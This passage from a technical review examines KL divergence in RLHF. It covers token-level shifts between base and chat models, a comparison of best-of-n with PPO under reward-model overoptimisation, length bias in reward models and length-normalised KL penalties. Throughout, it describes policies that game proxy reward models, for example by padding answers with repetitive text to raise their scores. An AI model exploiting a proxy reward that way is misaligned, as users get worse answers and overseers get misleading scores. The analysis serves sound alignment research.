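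In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested how such tokens affect a model's answers. They first repeated the rank comparison on larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, and found that the base model was uncertain at most of the shifted positions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base and chat versions of Llama-2 disagreed at more than 90 percent of the positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1. That probability was below 0.5 at only 11 percent of all positions, but these included over 80 percent of the shifted ones.

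In their method, the large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold. A small chat model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. One example asks how many students did not make the cut when 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team and 26 get called back. On its own, the base model immediately gave 21. When the small chat model supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

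The effect on scores was large. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters, base | 10.0 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters, chat | 25.5 |
| Base model with words from the small chat model | 46.2 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters, chat | 48.5 |

On puzzles that ask for the last letters of several words, the 27-billion-parameter base version of Gemma-2 solved 6.7 percent and the small tuned version solved 4.7 percent. When the two models generated answers together, they solved 86 percent, with about a tenth of the tokens coming from the small model.

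If outputs with the same final answer belong to the same class, then "So, let's" is more than wording, because it changes the probabilities of those answers. But the scores may overstate its effect on reasoning. Fei and colleagues took the last number in a response as its answer to a mathematics problem, so they would have marked a base model wrong if it solved the problem and then went on to another. Some of the gain could come from stopping at the right place. Stopping still matters to a user, and the sequence-level KL includes it through the end symbol.

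### Reasoning models and two kinds of training

The decline in divergence along an answer may not extend to reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems, mostly in mathematics, and checked how often a smaller "draft" model would have chosen a different top token. They tried three 1.5-billion-parameter draft models: a pretrained one, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason.

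The mismatch rate against the pretrained and instruction-tuned models fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose and stayed around 0.3. Common mismatches were "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". The rate was about 0.4 at the start of sentences and fell to about 0.15 within a few tokens. By contrast, when Li and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned model with a pretrained one, the rate fell and stayed low.

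None of the draft models was the base model of the large one, so some mismatches could come from the difference in size. But the small reasoning model's tokens closely matched the large model's from the beginning, so size probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Mismatch rates, like ranks, are not KL values. If the per-token KL follows the same pattern, though, a long chain of reasoning keeps adding divergence at each new sentence instead of moving closer to the base model's predictions.

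These openings also affect how well the model performs. "Wait" can lead a model to check its last step, even though it may look like a mannerism. Li and colleagues built a method in which a large model starts a sentence and a small one finishes it. On four benchmarks, it cut computation by 30 to 50 percent and kept 86 to 100 percent of the large model's performance.

The type of training affects how many tokens shift. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems into stories with worked solutions. They trained models on these using either supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions or GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They then used the rank method from 2023 to compare each trained model with its starting model.

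| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat against Llama-2 (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| After GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

In a 1,000-token answer, supervised fine-tuning would shift about 55 tokens, or 5.5 percent, and GRPO about 2 tokens. The starting models had already received instruction training, so the 5.5 percent can't come from learning to be an assistant for the first time. Learning to reproduce another source's text shifted nearly as large a share of tokens as all of Llama-2's chat tuning.

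The two training methods also shifted different kinds of words. Common shifted words included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid" after supervised fine-tuning, and "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined" after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues interpret the first group as a sign that the model picked up the phrasing of its training text, and the second as a sign of targeted changes to its reasoning. The percentages support this contrast better than the word lists do, because a reader can't tell without the surrounding sentence whether "sum" marks a new calculation or has just replaced "total".

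Different training settings may also explain some of the gap in percentages. Supervised fine-tuning ran for about 1,500 steps at five times GRPO's learning rate, while GRPO ran for 190 steps with a small KL penalty. In one GRPO run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the smoothed KL stayed below 0.004, while the average response grew from about 850 to 1,330 tokens. If that KL is a per-token average in nats, the total is at most 3.4 nats for a response of the original length and 5.3 nats for one of the final length.

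### A scale in bits per byte

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compared 66 pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned version, drawn from an earlier collection of 1,018 models. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text, a unit they used because models divide text into tokens differently. The mean was 1.5, which indicates that a few pairs had far larger values. The researchers identified the pairs from metadata on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and did not select for chat tuning.

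For a text of 1,500 bytes, the median is 600 bits, or 416 nats. At about four bytes per token, the text has 375 tokens, which gives 1.1 nats per token, more than 20 times the 0.05 nats in the earlier examples. With a beta of 0.05, a divergence of 416 nats would reduce the reward by 21 units.

But this figure is not the quantity that an RLHF penalty charges for. Kishino and colleagues measured it on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of existing text, instead of on the models' own outputs. The passages averaged 972 bytes. For each one, they computed the log-probability of the whole passage under every model. They then centred these values, so that only differences in how a model's log-probabilities vary from passage to passage remained, and took the squared distance between two models. For any pair, the calculation reduces to

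$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{s}\left[\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(s)}\right]$$

where *s* runs over the passages. In other words, the estimate is half the variance of the log-ratio, whereas the usual estimate is its mean over the policy's own outputs. The two agree if the log-ratio follows a normal distribution over those outputs, and roughly agree if the models are very close. On a fixed set of other texts, they can differ a lot. If fine-tuning made every passage less probable by the same factor, for example, the variance would be zero.

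The median of 0.40 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 nats in the log-ratio across passages. A chat model might produce this spread by becoming much worse at predicting source code but only slightly worse at predicting news, even if its answers to users barely changed.

The scale is more useful for comparing one change with another. Models that differed only in their random training seed were about 0.12 bits per byte apart, while random pairs from the same model family had a median divergence of 0.95. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits gave a median of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning. This compression teaches a model no new style or facts, so a divergence of that size need not come from either. Kishino and colleagues repeated the measurement for training checkpoints of one model on a new random sample from the Pile, and the results correlated at 0.99 with the originals.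 They did not test other kinds of text, such as answers to users.

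## Reward-model optimisation: reinforcement learning and best-of-n at the same divergence

Researchers studying how hard a policy can safely optimise a reward model usually plot the policy's scores against its KL divergence from the base model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did much to make this the standard scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They compared reinforcement learning (RL) with best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the reward. Changes in wording are one possible reason, because RL can shift the probabilities at every token, while best-of-n only selects among outputs the base model already writes.

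### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from human raters, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. It picked the better output in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these choices. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

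The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion parameters, or 6 billion in a few runs. Each had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, and that fine-tuned model is the base model here. For RL, Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in many small updates. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of experiments.

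As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They described the gold score *R* with two curves, using *d* for the square root of the KL:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data separately for each method (this β is not the penalty coefficient). Roughly, α is the early gain and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and the RL curve at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger *d*. The RL curve is infinitely steep at *d* = 0, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there.

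They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL runs went much further. In the 2026 lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert puts their KL at about ten times that of best-of-n, which would be around 100 nats.

Within one method, KL worked well as a scale. For example, the gold scores of the two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL.

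### Why length does not enter the best-of-n figure

Gao and colleagues could calculate the KL of best-of-n with a formula that depends only on *n*, so they did not have to estimate it from samples. To derive the formula, we rank all possible outputs by reward. For each output, we let *u* be the share of the base model's probability that lies on outputs ranked no higher. If each output is rare, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for outputs drawn from the base model.

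Best-of-n keeps the output with the largest *u* among *n* draws. The largest falls below a given value *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹. The base model's density is 1 everywhere. Selection changes nothing else about the output, so the KL between the two policies is the KL between these two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

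The second term appears because the average of log *u* under the new density is −1/*n*.

This formula does not depend on answer length. At *n* = 1,000 the KL is 5.9 nats whether the answers have 10 tokens or 10,000, even if the reward model prefers long answers and the selected ones are longer than average. The chain rule divides the same total over more positions when the answer is longer.

| *n* | KL of best-of-n | Per token, 300-token answers | Per token, 900-token answers |
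|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.033 | 0.011 |

Best-of-n also can't make any output more than *n* times as probable as it was under the base model. It would need about 9 million samples to reach the 15 nats of the earlier 300-token example, and about 10²⁰ to reach the 45 nats of the 900-token one.

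### When the formula is too high

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward favours one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all *n* draws produce it. As *n* grows, it almost always returns the better output, and its KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000 and keeps growing.

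The formula fails when the same output is likely to appear more than once among the samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ if no output has a probability above δ. For *n* = 1,000 and a δ of one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. Long free-form answers can easily be this rare, unlike an answer such as "Paris". If the base model gives the top-ranked output a probability of 1 percent, the KL of best-of-n cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, however large *n* is. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the base model's probability for the selected output.

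Their analysis assumes that no two outputs have the same reward, which affects how much of the KL comes from wording. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly half the time, in thousands of different phrasings. If a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0, best-of-1,000 almost always returns a correct answer, phrased as the base model would phrase it. The KL is 0.69 nats, all of it meaning-level. If the program is replaced by a neural reward model that also scores correct answers above wrong ones but gives each phrasing a slightly different score, the total rises to 5.9 nats. The meaning-level KL is still 0.69 nats, so the other 5.2 are wording KL.

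Most of the divergence in best-of-n can therefore come from wording too. Unlike in RL, this happens only where the reward model scores wordings differently, and the total divergence never exceeds the value given by the formula.

Gao and colleagues used the formula for all their best-of-n results. Any error in it would overstate best-of-n's KL divergence, so correcting it would only widen the gap with RL.

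### The extra divergence of RL

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two methods search. Best-of-*n* stays close to the base model, and its KL grows roughly with log *n*. In RL, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced. Without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

Does a high reward require that much KL? In theory it doesn't. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an argument that limits how much any policy can gain. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL of *K* can raise the average reward by at most

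$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

This also suggests why the square root of KL is a natural axis. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. By the formula above, that gain requires a KL of at least 5.25 nats. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.91 nats, so any other method could reach the same gain with at most 0.66 nats less.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with the policy that has the highest possible reward for its KL. If tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens, the two policies become equivalent as outputs grow longer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this result to outputs in which each token depends on the ones just before it. In both papers, *n* must grow exponentially with output length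 to maintain a fixed KL per token. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a variant that draws a random number of samples, and puts its KL within 0.007 nats of the optimum.

The optimal policy also gives an exact account of the excess. Call it π\*, and suppose that an RL policy π earns the same average proxy reward. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

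This holds because the log-ratio between π\* and the base model is a constant plus a multiple of the reward, so it has the same average under both policies. Yang and colleagues use the same relation to show that a policy with nearly the best reward for its KL must be close to π\*. If RL uses 100 nats to reach an average proxy score that π\* reaches with 10, the other 90 nats are the RL policy's divergence from π\* and don't raise that score.

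Gao and colleagues argue, for a similar reason, that researchers should not use KL to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward, so they raise the KL without raising either the proxy or the gold score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL.

### Is it wording?

Changes of phrasing fit this description well. In the earlier example, 40 altered choices of phrasing added 14.7 nats of divergence without increasing the reward. With the KL penalty at zero, the only part of Gao and colleagues' objective that discouraged such changes was PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy.

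But the equation above implies only that the excess brings no proxy reward on average. The policy might have converged on one of several equally good examples, or changed which facts it includes. It might also have raised the proxy reward of some answers and lowered that of others, which would be inefficient optimisation. Gao and colleagues did not group outputs by meaning, so their experiment cannot separate these possibilities, though some of their other results are relevant.

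The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score than when either score is plotted against KL divergence. We would expect this if RL made roughly the same changes as best-of-n, plus rewording that added many nats of divergence without affecting either reward model's score. However, RL at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, and later reached a higher peak gold score. Such rewording could not produce either difference, so at least some of what set the RL policy apart must have affected the gold score, whether through content or through a style that the gold model scores highly.

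How the KL grows during training also hints at its cause. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance the model's parameters have moved. If the updates pushed the parameters in random directions, the KL would grow in proportion to the number of updates. Growth with the square of the number of updates suggests steady movement in one direction, which makes aimless drift in phrasing less likely to be the main cause. A policy could still move steadily toward a particular style.

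A difference of a few nats can accompany a large change in meaning. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At *n* = 10 the selected answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At *n* = 100 it was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower, at −0.34. At *n* = 30,000 it was a pothole. By the formula, the move from sponge to tornado adds only 2.2 nats. This is a single question, and Gao and colleagues warn that individual questions don't follow the average trend cleanly.

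Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the comparison with openly available models and found similar trends. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their gold model 7 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement between human raters. Best-of-n produced shorter answers than PPO. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy named the right one, then repeated several times that it was a major hub and a popular destination. Coste and colleagues think the proxy had come to reward long answers regardless of their content.

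Some of PPO's divergence in that answer must come from its length. The repetition adds no new facts, so it might count as a change in wording under a test of factual equivalence. But it makes the answer worse, and the gold score fell in such runs. The excess KL can therefore still be harmful, even if it is mostly wording by that definition.

The KL values of best-of-n and PPO are harder to compare. Best-of-n reached 8.4 nats, at *n* = 12,500, while most PPO runs stayed below 150. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated the KL as half the average squared log-ratio, and they warn that the two scales differ. Schulman tested this estimator on pairs of normal distributions. It was 0.2 percent too high when the true KL was 0.005 nats, but 25 percent too high at 0.5 nats. In his example, the estimate equals the true KL plus half its square. If Coste and colleagues squared the log-ratio of each whole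 output, and the same relation held, an estimate of 150 would mean a true KL of about 16 nats, roughly twice that of best-of-n. If they squared each token's log-ratio and added up the results, the error would probably be much smaller, and PPO's true KL could be well over ten times that of best-of-n.

### What the KL penalty changed

Using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score. The frontier between gold reward and KL therefore stayed where it was. If RL makes changes that add KL but no reward, a penalty should improve this frontier by discouraging them. Instead, its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

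This counts somewhat against the wording explanation. If much of RL's KL came from phrasing that neither reward model scores, and the penalty removed part of it, then at the same total KL more of the penalised policy's divergence would have come from changes that do affect the scores. Its gold score should have been higher before the peak and lower after it. Gao and colleagues saw the expected rise in the proxy score but found that the gold score depended only on the KL. Perhaps the penalised policy replaced changes in phrasing with changes in features that the proxy overrates, or perhaps the gold score did shift, but by too little to show up in a few runs.

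Lambert disagrees in his textbook, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps. Coste and colleagues do not settle the disagreement, because they trained every policy for the same number of steps. A stronger penalty would therefore have kept the policy closer to the base model, much as early stopping would. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this reduced performance considerably. A better reward signal helped more. When they used the lowest score from five reward models, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in performance.

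### Later measurements

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites comparisons in which best-of-n often achieved a higher win rate than KL-regularised RL at a given KL. The win rate is how often raters or a reward model prefer the policy's output to the base model's. These comparisons use total KL, which favours best-of-n because its KL has an upper bound that doesn't depend on length.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold and proxy experiment in 2026 with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts from a base model with 4 billion parameters. They compared best-of-n with an idealised form of RL that weights each response in the pool by exp(reward/β), as the optimal policy would. They also varied *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to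 300,000.

The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log *M* under both methods. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, this curve explained 99 percent of the variation under both. This agrees with the theory that optimal RL and best-of-n should behave alike. But Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, and both of their methods only choose among responses that the base model wrote, so neither could produce new phrasing. Reweighting 8,192 equally weighted responses also limits the KL to log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, far below what Gao and colleagues saw with RL.

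A comparison that isolates the effect of length is still missing. Gao et al. and Coste et al. trained real policies but plotted total KL without matching answer lengths, and Aouad et al. had no trained policy whose answer lengths could be matched.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows in line with log(*pM*), where *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt and *M* is the number of comparisons. If the budget is set equal to log(*pM*), it is at most 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-n stays within this limit up to about 800,000 samples, however long the answers are. A trained policy that shifts its phrasing by 0.05 nats a token would reach the limit in about 250 tokens, even if its answers meant the same as before.

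## PPO with a summed KL penalty when reward rises with length

When a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, PPO tends to lengthen them. A KL penalty summed over tokens works against this, because each extra token can add to the sum. Whether answers get longer depends on how much reward the extra text brings per nat of divergence. In a set of experiments from 2023, PPO lengthened answers in every setting despite the penalty.

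### What a longer answer costs

Suppose a policy can either end its answer or write another 100 tokens. If the added text diverges from the base model by 0.05 nats a token, it adds 5 nats, and at a beta of 0.05 the penalty rises by 0.25 units of reward. The extra text pays only if it raises the score by more than that. For a single token that adds reward Δ*r* and divergence *k*, the condition is

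$$\Delta r>\beta k$$

Continuing past a natural stopping point also adds to the KL penalty. The 0.64 nats in the earlier example reduce the reward by 0.03 units at this beta.

The penalty for length varies greatly with beta. For the PPO runs in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), the researchers chose among coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5. The penalty for the same 100 tokens would range from 0.0005 to 2.5 units across those values.

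If longer answers bring no extra reward, the penalty favours short ones. Suppose training has fixed the policy's style, so that its phrasing diverges by κ nats a token whatever it writes, but the policy can still choose how often to write each length. The chain rule splits the penalty into a part for the choice of length and a part for phrasing, and the best mix of lengths is

$$P(n)\;\propto\;P_{\text{base}}(n)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(n)}{\beta}-\kappa n\right)$$

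where *n* is the number of tokens and *r*(*n*) is the average reward at that length. When all lengths earn the same reward, beta drops out. At 0.05 nats a token, an answer with 100 more tokens then loses a factor of about 150 in its odds against the shorter one. Actual training may stop well short of this optimum, but the pressure is toward answers shorter than the base model's.

This pressure comes from the altered phrasing. With the base model's own wording, κ would be zero and the pressure would disappear.

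### Three settings from 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters at a beta of 0.04, using three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT, with long-form answers to general questions and preferences from human raters
- Stack, with answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and preferences inferred from upvotes
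- RLCD, with assistant conversations in which a model wrote deliberately better and worse replies

They grouped the answers from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average rewards within each group. Length can't explain much of a gain within a group. On WebGPT, these gains made up only 2 percent of the total improvement in reward, and the rest came from a shift toward longer answers.

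| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of base model's answers, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO, beta = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean length after PPO, beta = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Reward gain, beta = 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of that gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The share at equal length was highest on Stack, probably because the base model's answers there were already close to the length limit.

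Tripling beta to 0.12 removed most of the extra length on WebGPT but had almost no effect in the other two settings. Still higher values kept training from converging. The condition above explains part of this pattern. On WebGPT, 130 additional tokens added about 0.80 units of reward, or 0.006 per token. At a beta of 0.04, an extra token therefore increases the reward net of the KL penalty if it adds less than 0.15 nats, and at 0.12 this limit drops to 0.05. On RLCD, length added about 0.02 units per token, so the limit was still 0.16 nats at the higher beta. Stack fits this explanation less well. Its limit falls to 0.06 nats, nearly as low as WebGPT's, yet its answers became only 7 tokens shorter. These limits are averages over the whole increase in length, and the reward for the last few tokens may have been quite different.

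The stronger penalty did not steer the policy toward better content. On RLCD, it cut the reward gain from 0.94 to 0.61, and the share of the gain that remained at equal length fell from 27 to 19 percent. The gain unrelated to length therefore shrank by about half, while the gain from length shrank by only about a quarter. The penalty grows with each nat of divergence, so it most discourages changes that bring little reward per nat, and longer answers apparently brought a lot. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models preferred the high-penalty policy's answers to those of standard PPO in only 43 to 45 percent of comparisons.

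Singhal and colleagues also tried to limit length more directly. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward, or leaving long outputs out of the updates, often stopped training from raising the reward at all. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation worked better. On WebGPT, it reduced the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated raters still chose the shorter answers 49 percent of the time, so the extra hundred tokens had raised the reward model's score with almost no effect on the raters' preferences. Every one of these runs that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the base model.

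In two examples, PPO changed the meaning of the answer as well as its length, so the additional KL can't all be wording KL. One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences, which began with muscle control and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Another question asks what a strong magnet can separate. The base model chose paper and plastic cups, while the PPO policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and then went through all the other options.

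### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on the number of tokens and peaked at a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the setting. They also tested a method without training, drawing eight answers from the base model and keeping the longest. The table shows how often the simulated raters preferred each method's answers to the base model's, with the mean length in tokens in brackets.

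| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length score | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length score, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A score that did not depend on content did about as well as the learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues took this as evidence against the reward models, and also against using win rates to measure progress, since the simulated raters may favour long answers too.

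The last row shows that answers can get much longer with little divergence if the policy keeps the base model's phrasing. By the best-of-n formula, keeping the longest of eight answers produces a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats. On RLCD, this nearly doubled the average length, from 59 to 117 tokens, with at most 0.02 nats per additional token. At a beta of 0.04, the penalty would have been at most 0.05 units.

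The results for the length score are harder to explain. The score depends only on length, so the best policy would write answers of each length exactly as the base model does. The longest-of-eight method also leaves the base model's text unchanged, so the two should be about equally good at similar lengths. But on RLCD, the trained policy won 64 percent of comparisons and the longest of eight won 52 percent, although the trained policy's answers were shorter. Answer lengths may vary more under one method than the other, which could account for some of the gap. If that doesn't explain all of it, training must have changed the text in ways that brought no reward.

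Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped. Repetitive padding would probably have a high KL, so a policy that has to reach the target length under a penalty may learn to write fuller descriptions instead. The weaker results without the penalty support this, at least on RLCD. If this explanation is right, some of the divergence that earned no reward still improved the answers.

### Why reward models favour length

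The preference data favored longer answers only mildly. The longer answer was preferred in 56 percent of pairs on WebGPT, 60 percent on Stack and 63 percent on RLCD. The reward models exaggerated this tendency. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged between 0.55 and 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had trouble learning from most of the pairs. In most of the pairs they did learn with confidence, the longer answer was the preferred one. Their most confident mistakes came from scoring the longer answer higher when the shorter one was preferred.

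On Stack, removing pairs until neither long nor short answers had an advantage reduced the correlation between length and reward to −0.09. PPO with the reward model trained on this balanced data shortened the answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the simulated raters preferred them to those of standard PPO 57 percent of the time. A summed KL penalty should shorten answers once longer ones no longer earn higher rewards, though the slightly negative correlation may have contributed. Balancing the data did not work reliably. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and on WebGPT the balanced reward model picked the better answer 53 percent of the time, barely above chance.

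The problem persists in later models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 for reward models whose training was meant to remove length bias. A further correction left two of these roughly unchanged and raised the highest to 0.44. These correlations alone do not prove bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

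Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use a test that comes close to separating the two. They take a pair of answers, rewrite one to a different length, for example by adding or deleting filler and redundant sentences, and use a classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged. If the rewrite reverses the reward model's preference, the original preference depended on length. They flag a pair as biased when more than half of the rewrites do this. The test thus shows whether the reward model rewards wording when meaning is fixed. Training on the flagged pairs with corrected labels, together with pairs that differ in content at equal length, reduced the bias and led to more concise policies.

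Reward models can also give higher scores for other features of form, such as exclamation marks and bold text, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). *CoLD* (2025) finds a length bias in models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and links it to redundant phrasing as well as the number of tokens. Answers can also grow longer without a learned reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites measurements of this happening when a rubric supplies the reward, because 90 percent of the rubric's weight is on things an answer should include, and longer answers satisfy more of those criteria.

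Removing the preference for length altogether causes errors, since people sometimes want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work on two remedies, balancing the data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the correlation between reward and length but made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where raters preferred the longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled.

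### Dividing the penalty by length

A developer can remove the summed penalty's pressure toward short answers by dividing it by the number of tokens. *Distill Where the Student Goes* takes this approach for a small model that learns to answer questions in several languages from English documents. There the penalty measures divergence from a larger teacher model instead of the base model, but the algebra is the same. If an answer has *T* tokens with an average KL of *m*, then

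$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}_t=(\beta T)\,m$$

Dividing the summed KL by the answer's length in tokens, *T*, keeps the penalty on the average KL per token equally strong at any length, so the developer can use the same coefficient for tasks with longer or shorter answers.

The drawback is that extra text can now lower the penalty. Adding a token with divergence *k* changes the average by

$$\frac{k-m}{T+1}$$

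This is negative whenever the new token diverges less than the average so far. For example, if the coefficient on the average is 15, an answer of 300 tokens at 0.05 nats each has a penalty of 0.75, as before. If the policy adds 300 tokens with almost no divergence, the total stays at 15 nats, but the average halves to 0.025 and the penalty falls to 0.375. Padding therefore raises the penalized reward by 0.375, even if the reward model gives the longer answer the same score.

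Text with low KL divergence is easy to find. In the chat models described earlier, per-token KL fell toward the end of an answer, and the base model can usually predict a sentence easily if it repeats an earlier one.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar dilution of the reward in PPO, whose loss averages over the tokens of a response. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four mathematics problems that it always failed, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer. They argue that the averaging caused the growth, because a longer response spreads the same negative reward over more tokens. The evidence is a correlation in one small run, but averaging would dilute a KL penalty in the same way.

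*Distill Where the Student Goes* notes that the standard formula for the best policy also stops holding when the penalty is divided by length. Under the summed penalty, two outputs with equal rewards keep their base-model odds. For example, if a base model has two outputs, of 300 and 900 tokens, with equal probabilities and equal rewards, the best policy leaves both probabilities at 0.5. If a developer divides each output's log-ratio by its length, the best policy instead gives the longer output a probability of 0.71. The longer output's positive log-ratio is divided by 900 and the shorter output's negative log-ratio only by 300, so the average falls below zero. This improves the objective by only about 0.004 units at a penalty coefficient of 15, but the best policy no longer matches the base model even though the rewards are equal.

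A penalty that averages exact per-token KLs avoids this oddity because it can't be negative. But the same early change of phrasing still adds less to the penalty when a longer answer follows.

A limit on the average KL per token also limits the total KL if the developer caps the length of outputs. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, an expected average of 0.05 nats per token allows a sequence-level KL of up to 51 nats.

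### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Whether either kind of penalty affects length also depends on where the developer puts it. RLHF with PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, so training makes a token less likely if high log-ratios tend to follow it. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss, so training treats the sampled text as fixed and moves the model's probabilities at each position closer to the base model's.

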